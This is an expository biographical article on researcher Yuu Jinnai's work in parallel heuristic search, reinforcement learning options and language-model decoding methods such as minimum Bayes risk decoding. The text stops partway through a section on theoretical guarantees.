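# Yuu Jinnai: research career from heuristic search and reinforcement learning to language-model alignment at CyberAgent AI Lab

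## The career in outline, and parallel heuristic search at the University of Tokyo (2011–2017)

Yuu Jinnai (陣内佑) is a computer scientist at CyberAgent AI Lab, the research laboratory of the Tokyo internet company CyberAgent. Jinnai studies how language models choose the text they produce and how they learn from human preferences. Jinnai earlier studied parallel heuristic search at the University of Tokyo and reinforcement learning at Brown University in the United States.

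The dates here come from *陣内 佑*, Jinnai's entry in researchmap, a Japanese directory of researchers. Jinnai was an undergraduate at the University of Tokyo from 2011 to 2015 and a master's student there from 2015 to 2017. The entry also lists study at Brown from 2017 to 2020, but the only degree it includes is the Tokyo master's. Jinnai held short posts in 2017 and 2019 and a longer one outside academia from 2020 to 2023, and has worked at CyberAgent since 2023. Jinnai also wrote a Japanese textbook on heuristic search, published in April 2025.

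On the opening slides of a July 2025 talk, *なぜLLMに強化学習が使われるのか* ("Why reinforcement learning is used for LLMs"), Jinnai (2025) listed sequential decision making as a research interest, followed by planning and search (with "text generation" in brackets) and reinforcement learning (with "RLHF", reinforcement learning from human feedback, in brackets). In this list, his work on language models appears as a case of his older topics, search and reinforcement learning.

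### Sequential decisions, search and learning

In a sequential decision problem, an agent picks actions one after another, and each action changes the state the agent faces next. Solving a sliding puzzle and writing a sentence word by word are both examples.

Heuristic search suits problems in which an agent can work out in advance what each action does. It finds a short path from a start state to a goal, guided by an estimate of the remaining distance. When the agent cannot predict the effects of its actions, it can use reinforcement learning to learn from rewards, by trial and error, which actions to take. The result is a policy, a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. A language model gives a probability to every possible next piece of text, given the text so far. It is therefore a policy if the text so far is treated as the state and the next piece as the action.

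### A* on many processors

Alex Fukunaga supervised both of Jinnai's Tokyo theses. The bachelor's thesis (2015) analysed the wasted work in parallel search on multicore machines. In the acknowledgements of the master's thesis, *On Hash-Based Work Distribution Methods for Parallel Best-First Search* (2017), Jinnai recalls coming from a different field and knowing almost nothing about computer science at the start. The journal version of the same title (Jinnai and Fukunaga, 2017) is the fullest account of the research, combining two conference papers from 2016 and adding a new method.

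The starting point is A* ("A star"), a search algorithm from 1968. A* gives each state it finds a score f = g + h, where g is the cost of the best path found so far from the start to that state, and h is an estimate of the cost from there to the goal. It keeps an "open list" of states it has found but not yet expanded. It repeatedly takes the state with the lowest f from this list and expands it, generating every state one move away. A "closed list" records the states already expanded so that A* doesn't repeat work. If h never overestimates, the path A* returns has the lowest possible cost.

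A standard test is the 15-puzzle, which has fifteen numbered tiles and one gap on a 4×4 board. A common h adds up the rows and columns each tile still has to travel. One hard instance in the journal article took A* more than four million expansions. A* also has to store every state it expands, so it can run out of memory as well as time, which is the second reason to spread the search over several machines.

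Akihiro Kishimoto, Fukunaga and Adi Botea introduced Hash Distributed A* (HDA*) in 2009 to do the spreading. (The three later wrote a survey of parallel A* with Jinnai, in 2017, and a handbook chapter on the subject in 2018.) In HDA* each processor runs A* with its own open and closed lists. A hash function, a fixed recipe that turns a state into a number, decides which processor owns which state. Each processor then loops through two steps:

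1. Read the incoming messages and put any new states on the open list.
2. Expand the best state on the list, compute the hash of each resulting state, and send each one to its owner.

If two processors reach the same state by different routes, both send it to the processor that owns it, which detects the duplicate. Messages are asynchronous, so no processor waits for another.

Everything then depends on the hash. The original HDA* used Zobrist hashing, a technique from 1970. Describe a state as a list of features x₀, x₁, …, xₙ, such as "tile 8 is in position 5". Before the search starts, give each possible feature a random string of bits, R[x]. The hash of a state is

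Z(s) = R[x₀] xor R[x₁] xor … xor R[xₙ]

where xor compares two strings bit by bit and writes 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. The remainder after dividing the hash by the number of processors P gives the owner. Since the strings are random, the states spread almost evenly. For the same reason a new state has only a 1/P chance of landing on the processor that generated it, and HDA* sends about 1 − 1/P of all new states elsewhere. With P = 8 that is 7 in 8, or 0.875. Jinnai and Fukunaga measured 0.86 on the 15-puzzle.

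They call this fraction the communication overhead. Search overhead is the number of extra states a parallel search expands compared with ordinary A*, divided by the number A* expands. It comes largely from poor load balance. If one processor is assigned too many of the promising states, the others meanwhile expand states that A* would never have expanded.

A poor hash function can severely harm HDA*'s performance, and one had distorted an earlier comparison. In 2010, Burns, Lemons, Ruml and Zhou found that a rival algorithm, SafePBNF, beat HDA*, but their HDA* did not use Zobrist hashing. With eight processors on the 15-puzzle, its hash depended only on the relative positions of tiles 12, 13 and 14. When Jinnai and Fukunaga repeated the comparison, they recorded how far each program strayed from the order in which A* expands states. On the 50 hardest puzzles, the average displacement was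 about 10,000 places for HDA* with Zobrist hashing, 141,000 for SafePBNF and 4.5 million for the HDA* that Burns and colleagues had tested. With Zobrist hashing, HDA* beat SafePBNF on sliding puzzles that took more than about ten seconds. It lost on quicker ones because, at the start of a run, most processors have nearly empty lists and expand whatever poor states arrive first.

Zobrist hashing also has a drawback when pathfinding on a grid, because expanding a cell takes so little time that sending it to another processor takes relatively long. With eight processors, it ran only about 2.6 times as fast as A*. Burns and colleagues had also proposed assigning states by a coarse summary, or abstraction, which on the grid gave whole 100×100 blocks of cells to one processor. This method ran 4.2 times as fast as A*, with the same search overhead and a communication overhead of 0.01 instead of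 0.87. On the 15-puzzle, Zobrist hashing was faster, with a speedup of 5.1 against 3.9 for abstraction, because the abstraction ignored all but three tiles and balanced the load badly.

### Grouping features before hashing

*Abstract Zobrist Hashing*, which Jinnai and Fukunaga presented at the AAAI conference in 2016, combines the two ideas. A function A first maps each feature to a group, and only the groups have random strings:

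AZ(s) = R[A(x₀)] xor R[A(x₁)] xor … xor R[A(xₙ)]

Two features in one group share a string, so swapping one for the other leaves the hash unchanged. All the features still count towards the hash, which keeps the load balanced. The program can fill in the table of strings once, before the search, so the grouping adds no computation afterwards.

The 8-puzzle, the 3×3 version of the sliding-tile puzzle, is small enough to follow by hand. One possible board has 4, 1 and 2 in the top row, 3, 5 and 6 in the middle row, and 7, 8 and the gap in the bottom row. For every tile, the three positions in a row form one group. If the board's hash is 110 in binary, which is 6, then processor 6 of eight (numbered 0 to 7) owns it.

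- Slide tile 8 to the right. It stays in the bottom row, its group is the same as before, and the hash is still 110. Processor 6 keeps the new state and sends no message. Under plain Zobrist hashing the two positions would have separate strings, and the state would leave with probability 7/8.
- Slide tile 6 down instead. It crosses from the middle row to the bottom row. If the string for "tile 6, middle row" is 101 and the one for "tile 6, bottom row" is 001, the new hash is 110 xor 101 xor 001 = 010. Processor 6 sends the state to processor 2.

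Larger groups reduce the number of messages, but beyond some point they spread the work less evenly. Jinnai and Fukunaga first defined the groups by hand and tested them on up to 16 cores, using the 15-puzzle, the 24-puzzle and multiple sequence alignment. Multiple sequence alignment means inserting gaps into DNA or protein sequences to line them up with the lowest total penalty. Abstract Zobrist hashing was the most efficient method on all three problems.

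### Finding the groups automatically

A general planner is a program that has to solve any problem a user can write in a formal language, so groups defined by hand are of little use to it. GRAZHDA*, the new method in the journal article, derives the groups from the problem description.

Ideally, the work would be divided by cutting the graph of all relevant states, with an edge for every move, into P parts. Edges between parts would represent messages, and the sizes of the parts would determine the load balance. But building that graph amounts to solving the problem, so GRAZHDA* cuts much smaller graphs, one for each variable used to describe a state, such as the location of a package. Each graph has a node for every value of the variable and an edge wherever some action changes one value into another. GRAZHDA* splits each graph in two and uses the halves as the groups for abstract Zobrist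 hashing. If an action crosses no cut in any of the graphs, the new state has the same owner as its parent.

To choose the cut, the program maximises what graph theorists call sparsity:

sparsity = (|S₁| × |S₂|) / E(S₁, S₂)

where |S₁| and |S₂| are the shares of nodes in the two halves and E is the total weight of the edges between them. The top of the fraction is largest when the halves are equal, which helps load balance. The bottom is smallest when few actions cross, which cuts communication. The article's example is a delivery problem with ten locations in one city and six in another, and a single air link between the cities. An earlier method by Jinnai and Fukunaga insisted on two halves of eight and cut 21 edges. The sparsest cut accepts the 10–6 split and cuts one, the air link.

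Jinnai and Fukunaga also give a formula for what the trade is worth. If c is the time needed to send a state divided by the time needed to process one, the estimated efficiency (speedup divided by number of cores) is

1 / ((1 + c × communication overhead) × (1 + search overhead))

With c = 1, actual efficiency on 48 cores was about 0.86 times the estimate. Zobrist hashing, for example, sends about 98% of new states to other cores, so even with no search overhead its estimated efficiency is 1/1.98, or roughly 0.51. That corresponds to a speedup of 24. Multiplying by 0.86 gives about 21, close to the measured average of 20.5.

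The main experiment ran 21 planning problems from the International Planning Competition on a cluster of six eight-core machines. The problems included stacking blocks, running elevators and routing packages. Ordinary A* took 382 seconds on average.

| Method, 48 cores | Average speedup | Communication overhead | Search overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zobrist hashing | 20.5 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| State abstraction, with size adapted to the problem | 24.1 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
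| Grouping that skips the most frequently changing variables (2016) | 28.7 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| GRAZHDA* | 30.9 | 0.38 | 0.17 |

GRAZHDA*'s average gain over plain Zobrist hashing is about 50%. Its average gain over the best of Jinnai and Fukunaga's own 2016 methods is only around 8%, though it doesn't require anyone to decide how many variables to skip. GRAZHDA* also did clearly worse on some problems. On one elevator problem, its speedup was 16, compared with 28 for Zobrist hashing, because its search overhead rose to a third.

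GRAZHDA* was also faster than Zobrist hashing on 128 virtual cores rented from Amazon, averaging 43 seconds on ten problems against 66. On the 24-puzzle with eight cores, it reached a speedup of 7.84, almost the same as the 7.85 of the hand-drawn groups, and on the 15-puzzle it produced exactly the hand-drawn groups. A slow heuristic could remove its advantage, since messages then take up relatively little of the running time, but GRAZHDA* still led 26 to 19 on 48 cores with a heuristic that made each expansion about 14 times slower. That test used a different set of problems.

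One limit of the method is that cutting the small graphs only approximates cutting the real one. Jinnai and Fukunaga built an impractical reference version that did cut the real graph, and its estimated efficiency was higher. They suggest that merging several variables into one graph before cutting might close some of the gap, and that another objective might suit the small graphs better than sparsity. The model also assumes that all pairs of cores are equally far apart, which is already doubtful in a cloud cluster. With thousands of cores, a method would probably have to account for distance.

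### Pruning useless actions

All of this relies on having a description of the problem to group or cut. Jinnai's other project with Fukunaga does not need one. *Learning to Prune Dominated Action Sequences in Online Black-Box Planning*, which the two presented at AAAI in 2017, deals with planners that can use a simulator to find the state an action leads to, but have no access to the simulator's rules. Calls to the simulator take most of the time, so the aim is to make fewer of them.

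The test bed was the Arcade Learning Environment, which emulates the Atari 2600 game console. It always offers 18 actions, which combine nine joystick positions with the fire button pressed or not pressed. In many games, the button does nothing in some or all situations, so nine of the 18 actions produce states the planner already has. Longer action sequences can also be useless, such as firing a second time while the first missile is still reloading.

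Planning researchers had already defined when one action sequence dominates another: it costs no more, is available whenever the other is, and always leads to the same state. A program can check this directly if it has the rules, but not if it can only observe a simulator from outside, because an action that looks useless may be useless only for the moment. For example, "left" does nothing while the character stands against the left wall. As the planner searches, the 2017 method uses the state transitions already explored to detect dominated sequences, and then avoids them. Jinnai and Fukunaga applied it to breadth-first search, which explores states in order of their distance from the start, and to Iterated Width, which discards states that show nothing new.

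The resemblance to reinforcement learning is plain. In both cases an agent without a rulebook has to find out by acting which actions are worth taking. A planner has one great advantage, though: it can try an action in simulation, look at the result and go back. Researchers have kept comparing the two approaches on the same games. Ayton and Asai (2021), in *Is Policy Learning Overrated?*, describe planners of the Iterated Width family as promising on Atari while needing far fewer interactions with the game than reinforcement learning. (Masataro Asai was one of the labmates Jinnai thanked in the master's thesis.)

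The same year, Jinnai and Fukunaga tried to apply this pruning to reinforcement learning. Their paper at the 2017 conference of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, *ドメイン非依存強化学習エージェントのための冗長なアクションの検出手法* ("A method for detecting redundant actions for domain-independent reinforcement learning agents"), proposed that a learning agent occasionally pause to run a small tree search. The agent would use the search to set a weight θ(a) for each action a, low for actions that tend to produce duplicate states. It would then choose actions in proportion to θ(a) × π(s, a), where π(s, a) is the probability its policy gives to action a in state s. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes actions that earn little reward less likely. The weight would do the same for actions that merely repeat others, which rewards alone do not reveal. The paper contains no results, as the two were still testing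 the idea on Atari games with SARSA, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It lists a second affiliation for Jinnai, the Center for Advanced Intelligence Project at the Japanese research institute RIKEN.

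## Reinforcement learning at Brown University, and work outside academia (2017–2023)

At Brown, Jinnai studied which multi-step actions an agent should have in addition to its basic ones, following earlier work in Tokyo on finding useless action sequences that a planner could drop.

Jinnai's papers from these years give Brown as the affiliation but name no degree programme or adviser. Researchmap lists only the Tokyo master's, so there are no grounds for crediting Jinnai with a Brown doctorate. The most likely adviser is George Konidaris, the last author of all three of Jinnai's main conference papers on the subject. Konidaris came to Brown in 2016 and directs its Intelligent Robot Lab (Brown CS, 2026). His home page describes his focus as agents that learn "abstraction hierarchies" for fast planning, which is close to Jinnai's work. At Brown, Jinnai also regularly co-wrote papers with Michael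 Littman, a reinforcement learning researcher, and David Abel. Abel's dissertation, *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), has a chapter based on a joint paper that Abel describes as "led by Yuu Jinnai".

### Markov decision processes and options

A Markov decision process, or MDP, is the usual mathematical form of a sequential decision problem. It has five parts:

- a set of states S
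- a set of actions A
- a transition function T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′
- a reward function R(s, a)
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less

The value of a state is the total discounted reward an agent can expect from there on.

An option is a multi-step skill that the agent can choose as if it were a single action. Formally, it is a triple (I, π, β). The initiation set I contains the states where the option can start, π is the policy the agent follows while the option runs, and β gives the probability of stopping in each state. For the option "leave the room", I would contain every square in the room, π would move the agent towards the door, and β would be 1 in the doorway and 0 elsewhere.

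A badly chosen option can slow learning, since it gives the agent one more thing to try. By 2018 researchers had proposed many ways to choose options, such as favouring those that lead to doorways and other bottlenecks, to rarely visited states, or along parts of a path that successful attempts share. Jinnai objected that these methods followed intuitions and did not optimise any precise measure of performance, so researchers could compare them only by running them. Two papers at the 2019 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) each start from such a measure, one for planning and the other for exploration.

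### Options for faster planning

Jinnai, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Finding Options that Minimize Planning Time*, measure planning by the number of passes that value iteration needs. Value iteration is a standard way to solve an MDP whose rules are known. It starts with a guess V₀ for the value of every state and improves all the guesses in repeated passes:

Vᵢ₊₁(s) = max over o of [ R(s, o) + Σ T(s, o, s′) Vᵢ(s′) ]

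Here o is any action or option, the sum is over all states s′, and R and T already include the discount for the time an option takes. Planning ends once every value is within a chosen error ε of its true value.

Options can reduce the number of passes that planning takes. Suppose a corridor has its only reward at one end, the farthest square is ten moves away, and all value estimates start at zero. Each pass updates the values one square farther from the reward, so planning takes ten passes. With an added option that runs from the square six moves away to the goal, that square has its correct value after one pass, and the whole corridor does after five.

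The paper restricts itself to point options, which start in exactly one state and stop in exactly one state. Without some restriction the problem is trivial, because the best option is simply the optimal policy for the whole task. It then poses two problems:

- MinOptionMaxIter (MOMI): find the smallest set of point options with which value iteration finishes in at most ℓ passes.
- MinIterMaxOption (MIMO): find the set of at most k point options with which it finishes in the fewest passes.

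Both problems are NP-hard, so a fast algorithm for either would also solve a large family of problems that computer scientists believe have no fast algorithm. The proof uses one member of that family, set cover, which is the problem of deciding whether k of some given groups together contain every item. For example, the groups might be {1, 2, 3} and {3, 4, 5}. Each item becomes a state that leads to the groups containing it. Each group leads to a copy of itself, and the copy leads to the goal, so items are three moves from the goal. An option from a group straight to the goal brings that group's items within two moves. Planning can therefore finish in two passes with k options exactly when k groups cover all the items. In this example, k = 2 is enough.

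Finding a nearly smallest set is also hard. When the outcomes of actions are certain, no fast algorithm for MOMI can guarantee an approximation factor better than the order of log n, where n is the size of the problem, unless P = NP. When outcomes are uncertain, the bound rises to 2 to the power log^(1−ε) n for any ε above zero (a different ε from the error above), under a somewhat stronger assumption. That is only slightly less than n, and an algorithm can achieve a factor of order n by returning every candidate option.

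For problems with certain outcomes, Jinnai and colleagues give algorithms that come close to these limits. The one for MOMI, called A-MOMI, works in four steps:

1. For every pair of states s and s′, compute how many passes s would need if there were an option from s′ to the goal.
2. For each s′, collect the states that such an option would bring within ℓ passes.
3. Use a standard approximation for set cover to pick a small number of these collections that together include every state still needing help.
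4. Add an option to the goal from the state at the centre of each chosen collection.

A-MOMI always meets the limit of ℓ passes. When each action's outcome is certain, its set of options is at most on the order of log n times larger than the smallest possible set. A-MIMO, the algorithm for MIMO, uses the same distances but picks k centres to minimise the largest distance between any state and its nearest centre. Under the same condition, its result is within a factor of order log* k of the best possible, where log* k is the number of times one must take the logarithm of k to reach 1 or less. For k = 65,536 and logarithms to base 2, that is four times. Adding the best option one at a time is simpler but can fail. In the paper's six-state example, the best single option starts from state 5, but the best pair starts from states 2 and 4.

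The guarantees assume a single goal state that every optimal policy eventually reaches, and no cycle along which the agent could keep collecting reward. The analysis also leaves out the computation needed to model the options, assuming that the planner already knows where each one leads and what reward it earns. Running either algorithm takes more computation than solving the MDP, so neither saves time on a single task. They are useful as benchmarks. If a heuristic produces options as good as A-MIMO's on a deterministic problem, those options are provably not far from the best.

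The experiments used two small grids, an 11×11 grid divided into four rooms and an open 9×9 grid. Exhaustive search could find optimal sets of at most four options in ten minutes, while the approximations took a few minutes for any number. The options found by the approximations were similar to the optimal ones but not quite as good. In the four-room grid, the best starting points were near the doorways, so the older idea of placing options at bottlenecks worked well on this measure, at least when there were few options.

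The number of passes doesn't measure how much work each pass takes. *Toward Discovering Options that Achieve Faster Planning* (2022) instead proposes an objective based on the number of elementary operations. It favours options that reach a high return in few decisions, and it also favours having fewer options to consider at each decision. On a version of the four-room grid, the resulting options matched two hand-designed ones.

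### Covering options

A planner knows where the goal is. A learning agent often doesn't, and if rewards are sparse it may wander for a long time before meeting one. Jinnai, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Discovering Options for Exploration by Minimizing Cover Time*, look for options that shorten the wandering. (Jee Won Park was at Brown too, and Abel and Konidaris were the other co-authors.)

They model an agent that has not yet seen a reward as a random walk on the state graph, in which edges join states one action apart. They measure exploration by the cover time, the expected number of steps the walk needs to visit every state from the worst starting point. The expected number of steps to reach a goal is never more than the cover time, wherever the goal is. Real exploration algorithms are usually better than a random walk, so they treat the random walk as a worst case. As far as they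 knew, nobody had applied cover time to reinforcement learning before.

Minimising cover time directly is very hard, and new edges can even increase it, an effect known as Braess's paradox. The method therefore works on an upper bound from 1989:

cover time ≤ (n² ln n / λ₂) × (1 + o(1))

where n is the number of states and the last factor approaches 1 as n grows. λ₂ is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph's normalised Laplacian, I − D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2). In this matrix, I is the identity, A has a 1 for every pair of neighbouring states, and D lists how many neighbours each state has. The smallest eigenvalue is always zero. The second is larger the more tightly the graph hangs together, and its eigenvector gives each state a number so that neighbours tend to get similar ones. States with very different numbers are far apart.

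The algorithm follows from this:

1. Compute the eigenvector that belongs to λ₂.
2. Find the states with the largest and the smallest entry.
3. Create two point options, one in each direction between them, each following the shortest path.
4. Add the new edge to the graph and start again, until there are enough options.

Four states in a line, 1–2–3–4, illustrate the algorithm. λ₂ is 0.5 and the eigenvector is roughly (0.58, 0.41, −0.41, −0.58), so the algorithm joins states 1 and 4. This turns the line into a ring and raises λ₂ to 1. (With the simpler, unnormalised Laplacian, λ₂ rises from 0.586 to 2.) A random walk from one end of the line takes 9 steps on average to visit all four states, compared with 6 on the ring. From either middle state, the worst place to start, the average falls from 11 to 6. These counts treat an option as one step, although going from state 1 to state 4 still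 takes three moves.

A theorem in the paper guarantees that each new edge raises λ₂ by at least a certain amount, provided that λ₂ is not a repeated eigenvalue, every move is reversible, and every state is reachable. On the line, the guaranteed minimum is about 0.18 and the actual rise is 0.5. The theorem does not apply to the ring, where the second and third eigenvalues are both 1, and joining either pair of opposite corners leaves λ₂ unchanged.

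Even where the theorem holds, it applies only to the upper bound on the cover time. In the preprint of March 2019, Jinnai and colleagues concluded that the method guarantees a lower cover time; in the conference version, they claimed only that it lowers the upper bound. The bound can be far above the actual cover time. For the open 9×9 grid, the formula gives about 240,000 steps, ignoring the last factor, while the measured cover time was 460. The case for the method therefore rests mostly on measurements. On 100 random graphs of ten states, a higher λ₂ tended to go with a shorter cover time, and a shorter cover time with a faster random search for the goal.

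The main comparison was with eigenoptions, which Marlos Machado and colleagues had proposed in 2017. These also come from the Laplacian, but from many eigenvectors of the original graph, whereas covering options use one eigenvector and recompute it after each addition. With eight options each, the results were:

| Options | λ₂, four rooms | Cover time, four rooms | λ₂, 9×9 grid | Cover time, 9×9 grid |
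|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.023 | 1,094.8 | 0.12 | 460.5 |
| Eigenoptions | 0.054 | 695.9 | 0.19 | 261.5 |
| Covering options | 0.065 | 672.0 | 0.24 | 258.6 |

Covering options cut the cover time by 39% and 44%. Eigenoptions reduced it by nearly as much, with a gap of 3% in the four rooms and 1% on the open grid. The eigenoptions here were a simplified version that starts from a single state, whereas Machado's can start anywhere.

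Jinnai and colleagues then tested learning on six small problems, including a taxi that picks up passengers, the Towers of Hanoi and a large maze. Agents used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state. Averaged over five runs, covering options matched or outperformed eigenoptions on all six problems. The first few options helped most. In some tests, the agent had the complete state graph in advance but not the reward's location, which is realistic mainly when it faces many tasks in the same surroundings. In others, it had to build its options from what it had seen while learning. The clearest result in this second group came from the maze, where only the agents with options found the goal, and they did so reliably.

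### Deep covering options

Covering options need a list of all states, so they cannot be used on most interesting problems. Point options also work poorly when positions and speeds vary continuously, because the agent will almost never be in the exact state where an option starts. *Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Deep Covering Options* (2020), by Jinnai, Park, Machado and Konidaris, removes both obstacles. Machado, then at Google Brain, had invented the rival method.

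A neural network now takes the place of the eigenvector. It learns a function f that gives a number to any state, using only a sample of observed moves from s to s′. The main part of its training objective is

½ × average of (f(s) − f(s′))²

which is small when states one move apart get similar numbers. A function that gives every state the same number would make this zero, so a second term, adapted from a 2019 method by Wu, Tucker and Nachum, pushes f away from that solution. The option ends in any state where f is below a threshold, such as the lowest 30% of the sample, and it can start in all other states. To learn the option's policy, the agent gets an artificial reward of f(s) − f(s′) for each move, so it learns to go downhill on f towards the region it has explored least. It then explores with the new option available, and the cycle repeats.

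The first test was Pinball, in which an agent steers a ball through narrow passages between obstacles. A randomly acting agent rarely got through the passages without options, but did so consistently with the first option. Agents with up to three options collected far more reward than one without options, and came close to one that had practised with the real reward for the same number of episodes. They also beat agents using DIAYN ("Diversity Is All You Need"), another way of learning skills without rewards. This test was harder for DIAYN than its original tests, in which the agent starts from the skill that earns the most reward, because here the agent had to find out which skill was useful.

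Three simulated movement tasks gave mixed results. Options helped a great deal in PointFall, where the agent must push a block into a chasm to make a bridge and falls in if it simply heads for the goal. In PointMaze the gain was small when the agent made its options before the task began and clearer when it made them while learning. Options made little difference in PointPush in either case, since an agent without them can already solve the task. All these figures are averages of five runs, and the spread could be wide. In Pinball with three options, thresholds of 10%, 30% and 50% gave average rewards of 3.1 to 3.2, with a spread larger than the average.

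For Atari, the paper only plots where options ended in three games, including Montezuma's Revenge, and reports no scores. The options ended in different parts of the screen, and the method didn't need an expert to weed out useless ones, unlike earlier work on these games. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether the options would help an agent win. The link to cover time is also looser than before, because the network only approximates the eigenvector.

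Later papers continued this line of research but did not settle on covering options. *Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation* (2021) points out that an agent discovers covering options one at a time and each connects only two states, so the agent must go through several rounds of exploring and recomputing, though each round takes little work. Eigenoptions work well after a single round because the agent learns many of them in parallel. *Deep Laplacian-based Options for Temporally-Extended Exploration* (2023) cites Jinnai's work among the methods that take agents to places they would seldom reach by chance, but still describes how to define such options as a central question.

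### Learning across tasks

Jinnai's first ICML paper, *Policy and Value Transfer for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (2018), had Abel and Jinnai as joint first authors, with Konidaris and Littman among the others. The paper is about what an agent should carry over through a series of related tasks. It considers a starting policy, chosen to do as well as possible on average over the tasks the agent may face, and a starting estimate of how much each action is worth. These estimates should be too high rather than too low, because the agent soon tries an overrated action and corrects the estimate, but it may never try an underrated one. Since estimates that are far too high waste time, the paper's method, MaxQInit, starts each action at the highest value it had in any earlier task. After enough tasks, that value is very likely still high enough.

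Jinnai also co-authored the AlphaX paper (2020), which finds good neural network designs using tree search guided by a network that predicts their accuracy. *Lipschitz Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (2021), written with Abel, Littman and others, proves that similar tasks have similar optimal values and uses this to carry limits on an action's value from one task to another.

### Medical imaging, 2020–2023

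After Brown, Jinnai worked on medical images. A report on the industrial use of TSUBAME, a supercomputer at the Tokyo Institute of Technology, names Jinnai as project leader at Lily MedTech in the 2022 fiscal year. Lily MedTech is a University of Tokyo start-up, founded in 2016, that makes a ring-shaped ultrasound scanner for breast cancer (JST, *Starting a business for the early detection and treatment of breast cancer*, 2022). Jinnai's researchmap entry lists a single post from 2020 to 2023, which was very probably at this company. The entry also lists three articles from 2022 in Japanese medical-imaging periodicals, which is consistent with Jinnai working there.

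A 3D ultrasound scanner produces 24 to 91 cross-sections of each breast, and a doctor has to check all of them for a tumour that may be small. Jinnai's *Tumor Detection and Classification for 3D Ultrasound Computed Tomography* describes a program that would flag suspicious scans before a doctor reviews them. A neural network already trained on ordinary photographs scores each cross-section, and the highest score becomes the score for the whole stack. The data came from 186 patients at two sites. On single cross-sections, the network reached an AUROC of 0.86, meaning that it scores a cross-section with a tumour higher than one without in 86% of random pairs. The report gives no AUROC for whole stacks, which a doctor would need, and the program did not distinguish malignant from benign tumours.

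Jinnai also helped translate a reinforcement learning textbook into Japanese, and the translation was published in 2022. The first of the two short posts, in 2017, may have been at RIKEN's Center for Advanced Intelligence Project, which was Jinnai's second affiliation on a paper that year. The employer for the second, in 2019, is unidentified.

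## Choosing among a language model's outputs at CyberAgent AI Lab (2023 onwards)

At CyberAgent, Jinnai belongs to the AI Lab's reinforcement learning team. The work there began with decoding, the step that turns a language model's probabilities into one output text. Jinnai's main co-authors at the company are Tetsuro Morimura, Kaito Ariu, Kenshi Abe and Ukyo Honda. Abe studies how players learn in games. The keywords in Ariu's entry in the researcher database of Japan's National Institute of Informatics (*Ariu Kaito*) include sequential decision making and best arm identification, which means finding the best of several options from noisy trials. Yuki Ichihara of the Nara Institute of Science and Technology later became a co-author too, and was first author of two papers that analyse the group's methods.

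### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

A language model's most probable text is often a poor output, and there are too many possible texts to search them all for it. In a 2019 study of machine translation, Felix Stahlberg and Bill Byrne found that the most probable output was often empty. Many systems instead use beam search, which builds a text one piece at a time and keeps only a fixed number of the most probable beginnings. This gives better results, but the output is sometimes repetitive or never ends.

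Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding looks for a typical text instead of the most probable one. It draws N texts from the model and returns

y_MBR = the y that maximises (1/N) Σ u(y, y′)

where the sum is over all N texts y′, and the utility u(y, y′) measures how good y would be if y′ were the correct answer. In practice, u is usually some measure of similarity. The method dates from speech recognition research around 2000. Bertsch, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *It's MBR All the Way Down*, describe gains of several points on a wide variety of tasks without any extra training, at the price of more computing per answer. They add that few researchers in language processing used it.

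Standard MBR decoding estimates each text's probability by counting how often it appears in the sample. These estimates are crude because the sample is small relative to the number of possible texts, and unnecessary because the model normally provides the probability of every text it generates. In *Model-Based Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Text Generation*, Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2023) therefore keep one copy of each sampled text, weight it by the model's probability P(y′), and choose the y that maximises Σ u(y, y′) P(y′).

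Their example has five sampled translations. "But telling the truth is not a crime" appears twice and has probability 0.3. The same sentence with "However" in place of "But" also appears twice, but has probability 0.1. A third wording appears once, also with probability 0.1. Weighting the three wordings by count gives 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Weighting them by the model's probabilities, scaled to add up to 1, gives 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2.

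This weighting is provably the closest to the model's true distribution of all possible weightings of the sampled texts. Closeness here means low Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. In tests on translation, summaries and captions, counting needed about twice as many samples to get equally close.

At ICML in 2024, the group reported that its new method beat standard MBR in 43 of 56 settings when translating German and Russian into English, as measured by BLEU, which scores word overlap with a human translation. But the method relies on the language model's probabilities, which are too high for short texts. On one set of news summaries, it chose texts about 10% shorter than standard MBR did and scored lower. A correction for length mostly fixed this and raised the translation count to 47 of 56. On restaurant descriptions,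 the uncorrected method scored 16 against 22 for standard MBR. For translation from German, the paper also quotes another team's score of 40.8 for beam search with reranking, well above the best MBR score of about 36.

### Finding the medoid

Comparing every text with every other takes about N² evaluations of u, which is often a slow neural network. Jinnai and Ariu (2024), in *Hyperparameter-Free Approach for Faster Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, noticed that the text MBR decoding chooses is a medoid when −u is used as the distance. A medoid is the member of a set with the smallest total distance to all the others.

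Jinnai and Ariu adopted the existing fast medoid algorithm with the strongest known guarantee. It comes from Baharav and Tse's *Ultra Fast Medoid Identification via Correlated Sequential Halving* (2019), which builds on the theory of bandits, Ariu's field. The user limits the number of comparisons. In each round, the algorithm compares the remaining candidates with a random sample of reference texts, drops the worse half, and enlarges the sample. For 64 texts, comparing every text with every other takes 4,032 evaluations. With a limit of an eighth of that, the algorithm first compares all 64 candidates with one reference text, then the best 32 with two, and finally the last two with 42.

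On translation, summaries and image captions, the algorithm was roughly four to eight times as fast as full MBR decoding, with a marginal loss of quality. It matched an earlier pruning method even when that method had the best settings for the test data, which no real user would know. The proof that the algorithm usually finds the right text covers only a weaker version, which discards its reference texts after every round. The algorithm saves time only on the comparisons, as the model must still generate all N texts.

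### How many samples are enough

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, studied how quickly the choice improves with more samples. They define regret as the expected utility of the best possible text minus that of the text MBR decoding returns, both measured against what humans would write. With probability at least 1 − δ,

regret ≤ 3√(log(1/δ) / n) + (36/n)√(d log d) + 2 WD(P_human, P_model)

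where n is the number of samples. WD is the Wasserstein distance, the least total cost of turning one distribution into another by moving probability between texts. Moving it between similar texts is cheap.

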